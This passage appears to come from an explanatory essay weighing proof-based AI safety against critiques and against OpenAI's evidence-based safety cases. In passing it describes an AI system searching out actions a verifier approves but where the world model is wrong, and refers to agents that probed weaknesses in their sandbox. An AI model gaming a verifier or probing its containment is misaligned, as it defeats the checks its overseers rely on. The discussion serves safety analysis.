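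Defenders of the programme can reply that engineers have always relied on approximate models, and have used them to build bridges that stay up. They can also allow for errors by making the model cautious, for example by assuming that demand for electricity may be 20% higher than anyone expects. Critics can also examine the assumptions in a written model, while an informal judgement that a system "seems safe" leaves the same assumptions unstated.

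This reply is good for bridges, because traffic isn't directed at a bridge's weakest part, and reasonable for power grids. But an AI system that searches for actions the verifier will approve may find exactly those for which the world model is wrong, just as the agents in July looked for weaknesses in their sandbox. The chance δ then depends on how hard the system searches, so experience with less capable systems may not apply.

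Dickson's critique is therefore convincing against the claim that proof can make a general-purpose AI system safe in an open world, and Tegmark and Omohundro's phrase "the only path" is too strong. The critique is much weaker against narrower uses of proof. A proof that a chip stops without a signed permission is useful, even though people still have to decide when to sign.

OpenAI's safety cases combine tests of the isolation with evidence about how a model behaves. People then judge whether the combined evidence is good enough, without attempting to prove that the model will behave well. OpenAI calls such cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. Unlike an airliner, a model may gain new abilities while its developers are still writing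 the safety case for the old ones.
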